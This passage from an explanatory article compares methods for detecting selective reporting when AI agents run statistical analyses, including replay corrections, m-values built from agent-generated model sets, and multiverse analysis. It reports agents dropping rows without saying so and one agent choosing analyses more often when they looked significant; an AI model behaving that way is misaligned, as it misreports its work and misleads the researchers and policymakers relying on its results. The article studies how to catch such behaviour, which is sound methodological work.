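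The third assumption is especially important for exclusion criteria, because agents often drop rows without mentioning it. In the minimum-wage study, a stronger model compared the agents' descriptions of their analyses to check whether the analyses matched. Comparing the rows each analysis kept would be a better test.

The correction also changes only the p-value. The estimate stays at 2.97 employees, even though an agent that prefers significant results will tend to report estimates that are too large. Gunsilius and colleagues say the method could in principle produce corrected intervals too, with more computation.

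### How unusual is this analysis?

Miao and colleagues keep the data fixed and vary the analysis. Their m-value (short for multiverse value) measures how extreme a reported result is among the results that other acceptable analyses of the same data would give. If *t*₀ is the reported result and *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from a chosen set, then

*m* = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}.

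If 2% of the analyses give a result at or below the reported one, *m* is 0.04. Doubling the smaller share allows for extreme results in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value.

The set of analyses is hard to get. Miao and colleagues use a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap, in which a language model writes personas for the agents, including a neutral one, and the set includes every model these agents fit along the way. An AI reviewer then removes models with a serious error, and the m-value is based on where the reported result falls among the results of the remaining models.

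For the immigration question, 60 agents produced over 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed the review. The agents cost about $1.68 each, or around $100 in total, and researchers can use the same set of models to judge any number of results on that question.

Miao and colleagues compared 897 estimates from 42 human teams with this set. If the human estimates had been typical of it, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant estimates, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. One human estimate was about 12 standard errors below zero but had an m-value of 0.03, because 1.5% of the agents' models gave a result at least as extreme in that direction.

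Miao and colleagues regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. It could also mean that people and agents tend to use different methods. About 20% of the human estimates came from kinds of model that the agents never used, and those estimates could easily fall in the tails even if nobody chose the models for their results. Gunsilius and colleagues also found a fault in the data file that Miao and colleagues published, so the 13.5% needs to be recalculated with the corrected file.

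The m-value depends on which personas the researchers choose. As Gunsilius and colleagues point out, adding a strongly anti-immigration persona could produce more negative estimates and make a negative result look ordinary, although neither the result nor the data had changed. The m-value also depends on the review, which removed more than a quarter of the models. A stricter reviewer might have left a different distribution. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the personas, the prompts and the software. When they rebuilt the set with Codex, the two versions agreed on whether *m* was below 0.05 for 93% of the human estimates. That agreement is good, but two unrelated sets that each flagged 13.5% of the estimates would agree on about 77% even by chance.

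A result can look ordinary even when the agent selected the analysis for its significance. Gunsilius and colleagues calculated an unremarkable m-value of 0.23 for GPT-6-Luna's finding about support for the unemployed, but the replays had shown that the agent was much more likely to choose that analysis when it looked significant. If most agents search for significance in the same way, each agent's result will look typical compared with the others.

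### Multiverse analysis

Both methods are related to multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs every reasonable version of an analysis and reports all the results. According to *IPMAN* (2026), Steegen and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 for data-processing choices, and researchers now apply it to statistical models too.

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) works through an example with six choices and 144 combinations. One choice was an inclusion criterion, whether to include all news outlets or only those with at least 1,000 articles. The minimum could just as well have been 500 or 2,000, and the paper concedes that no multiverse can be considered exhaustive. Someone who knows the results could therefore shape a multiverse by choosing which options to list.

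In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), agents did this for 324 papers under rules that limit such choices. The agents that rebuilt and reviewed the data could not test the effect of the treatment. Another agent fixed the list of alternatives and the statistical tests before anyone estimated them, which amounts to preregistering a whole set of criteria. No agent could read published criticism of the paper it was analyzing.

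The set of options also needs checking, since agents often suggest invalid ones. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents proposed 1,857 options across ten assessments, and only 952 passed validation. The direction of an effect was mostly the same across the resulting analyses, but its significance often changed, usually because of one or two choices about the sample or the statistical test. For one finding, all 216 versions had the same sign, but only 58 of 191 distinct estimates were significant.

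The 30% doesn't measure how reliable such a finding is. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman describes how Claude Code summarized a multiverse of one of her papers by counting the significant results. She objects that the count has no clear meaning because the versions are not random draws from anything. Adding ten near-copies of one version would change the count. The same objection applies to the m-value, which describes a position within a declared set and doesn't measure how likely a claim is to be true.

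A researcher can get an error rate from a multiverse by testing all the versions together. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) describes a method that tests whether the effect is present in at least one version and adjusts each version's p-value for the number of others. The adjustment covers only the listed versions, so the researcher has to complete the list before seeing any results.

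### When different samples mean different populations

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) requires all the versions in a multiverse to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Many exclusion rules, such as different ways of removing impossible reaction times, meet this requirement. The job programme's two definitions of a participant do not. Its figures are 1,000 dollars for everyone who enrolled and 2,000 dollars for people who finished, and their average would describe neither group.

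Suppose 100 agents analyze the programme. Ninety-eight count only the people who finished and report 2,000 dollars, while two count everyone who enrolled and report 1,000. The m-value for 1,000 dollars is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the method would flag the figure the ministry needs as extreme. An agent that counted only finishers whatever the data showed would have a λ of 1 and need no correction, but its figure would still leave out the people who enrolled and didn't finish, whom the ministry needs to include.

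| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | Question it answers about the job programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | The stated error rate, if nobody chose the criteria for their results and the agent follows them | Planning, and a bad rule stays in force | How much did the people named in the plan gain? |
| Replay correction | Roughly the stated error rate in large samples, if its assumptions hold | Hundreds or thousands of agent runs, and a higher chance of missing real effects | Is the gain real for the group the agent chose? |
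| m-value | No error rate | About $100 per question | Is this figure unusual among those that agents report? |
| Multiverse analysis | An error rate only with a joint test of a list fixed in advance | Listing and checking the options | How much does the gain depend on the definition? |

The 3,000 replays of the minimum-wage analysis would have cost about $5,000 if each cost as much as one of Miao and colleagues' runs. Writing down who counts as a participant costs almost nothing, provided the researcher knows which population matters, as a ministry deciding whether to pay for more places does. The replay correction is more useful to a researcher who is exploring an unfamiliar dataset and may not know which population matters.

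A researcher can also combine the two by fixing the population and leaving other choices, such as the control variables, to the agent. With fewer choices open, the agent is likely to repeat the same analysis more often, which makes the multiplier easier to estimate.
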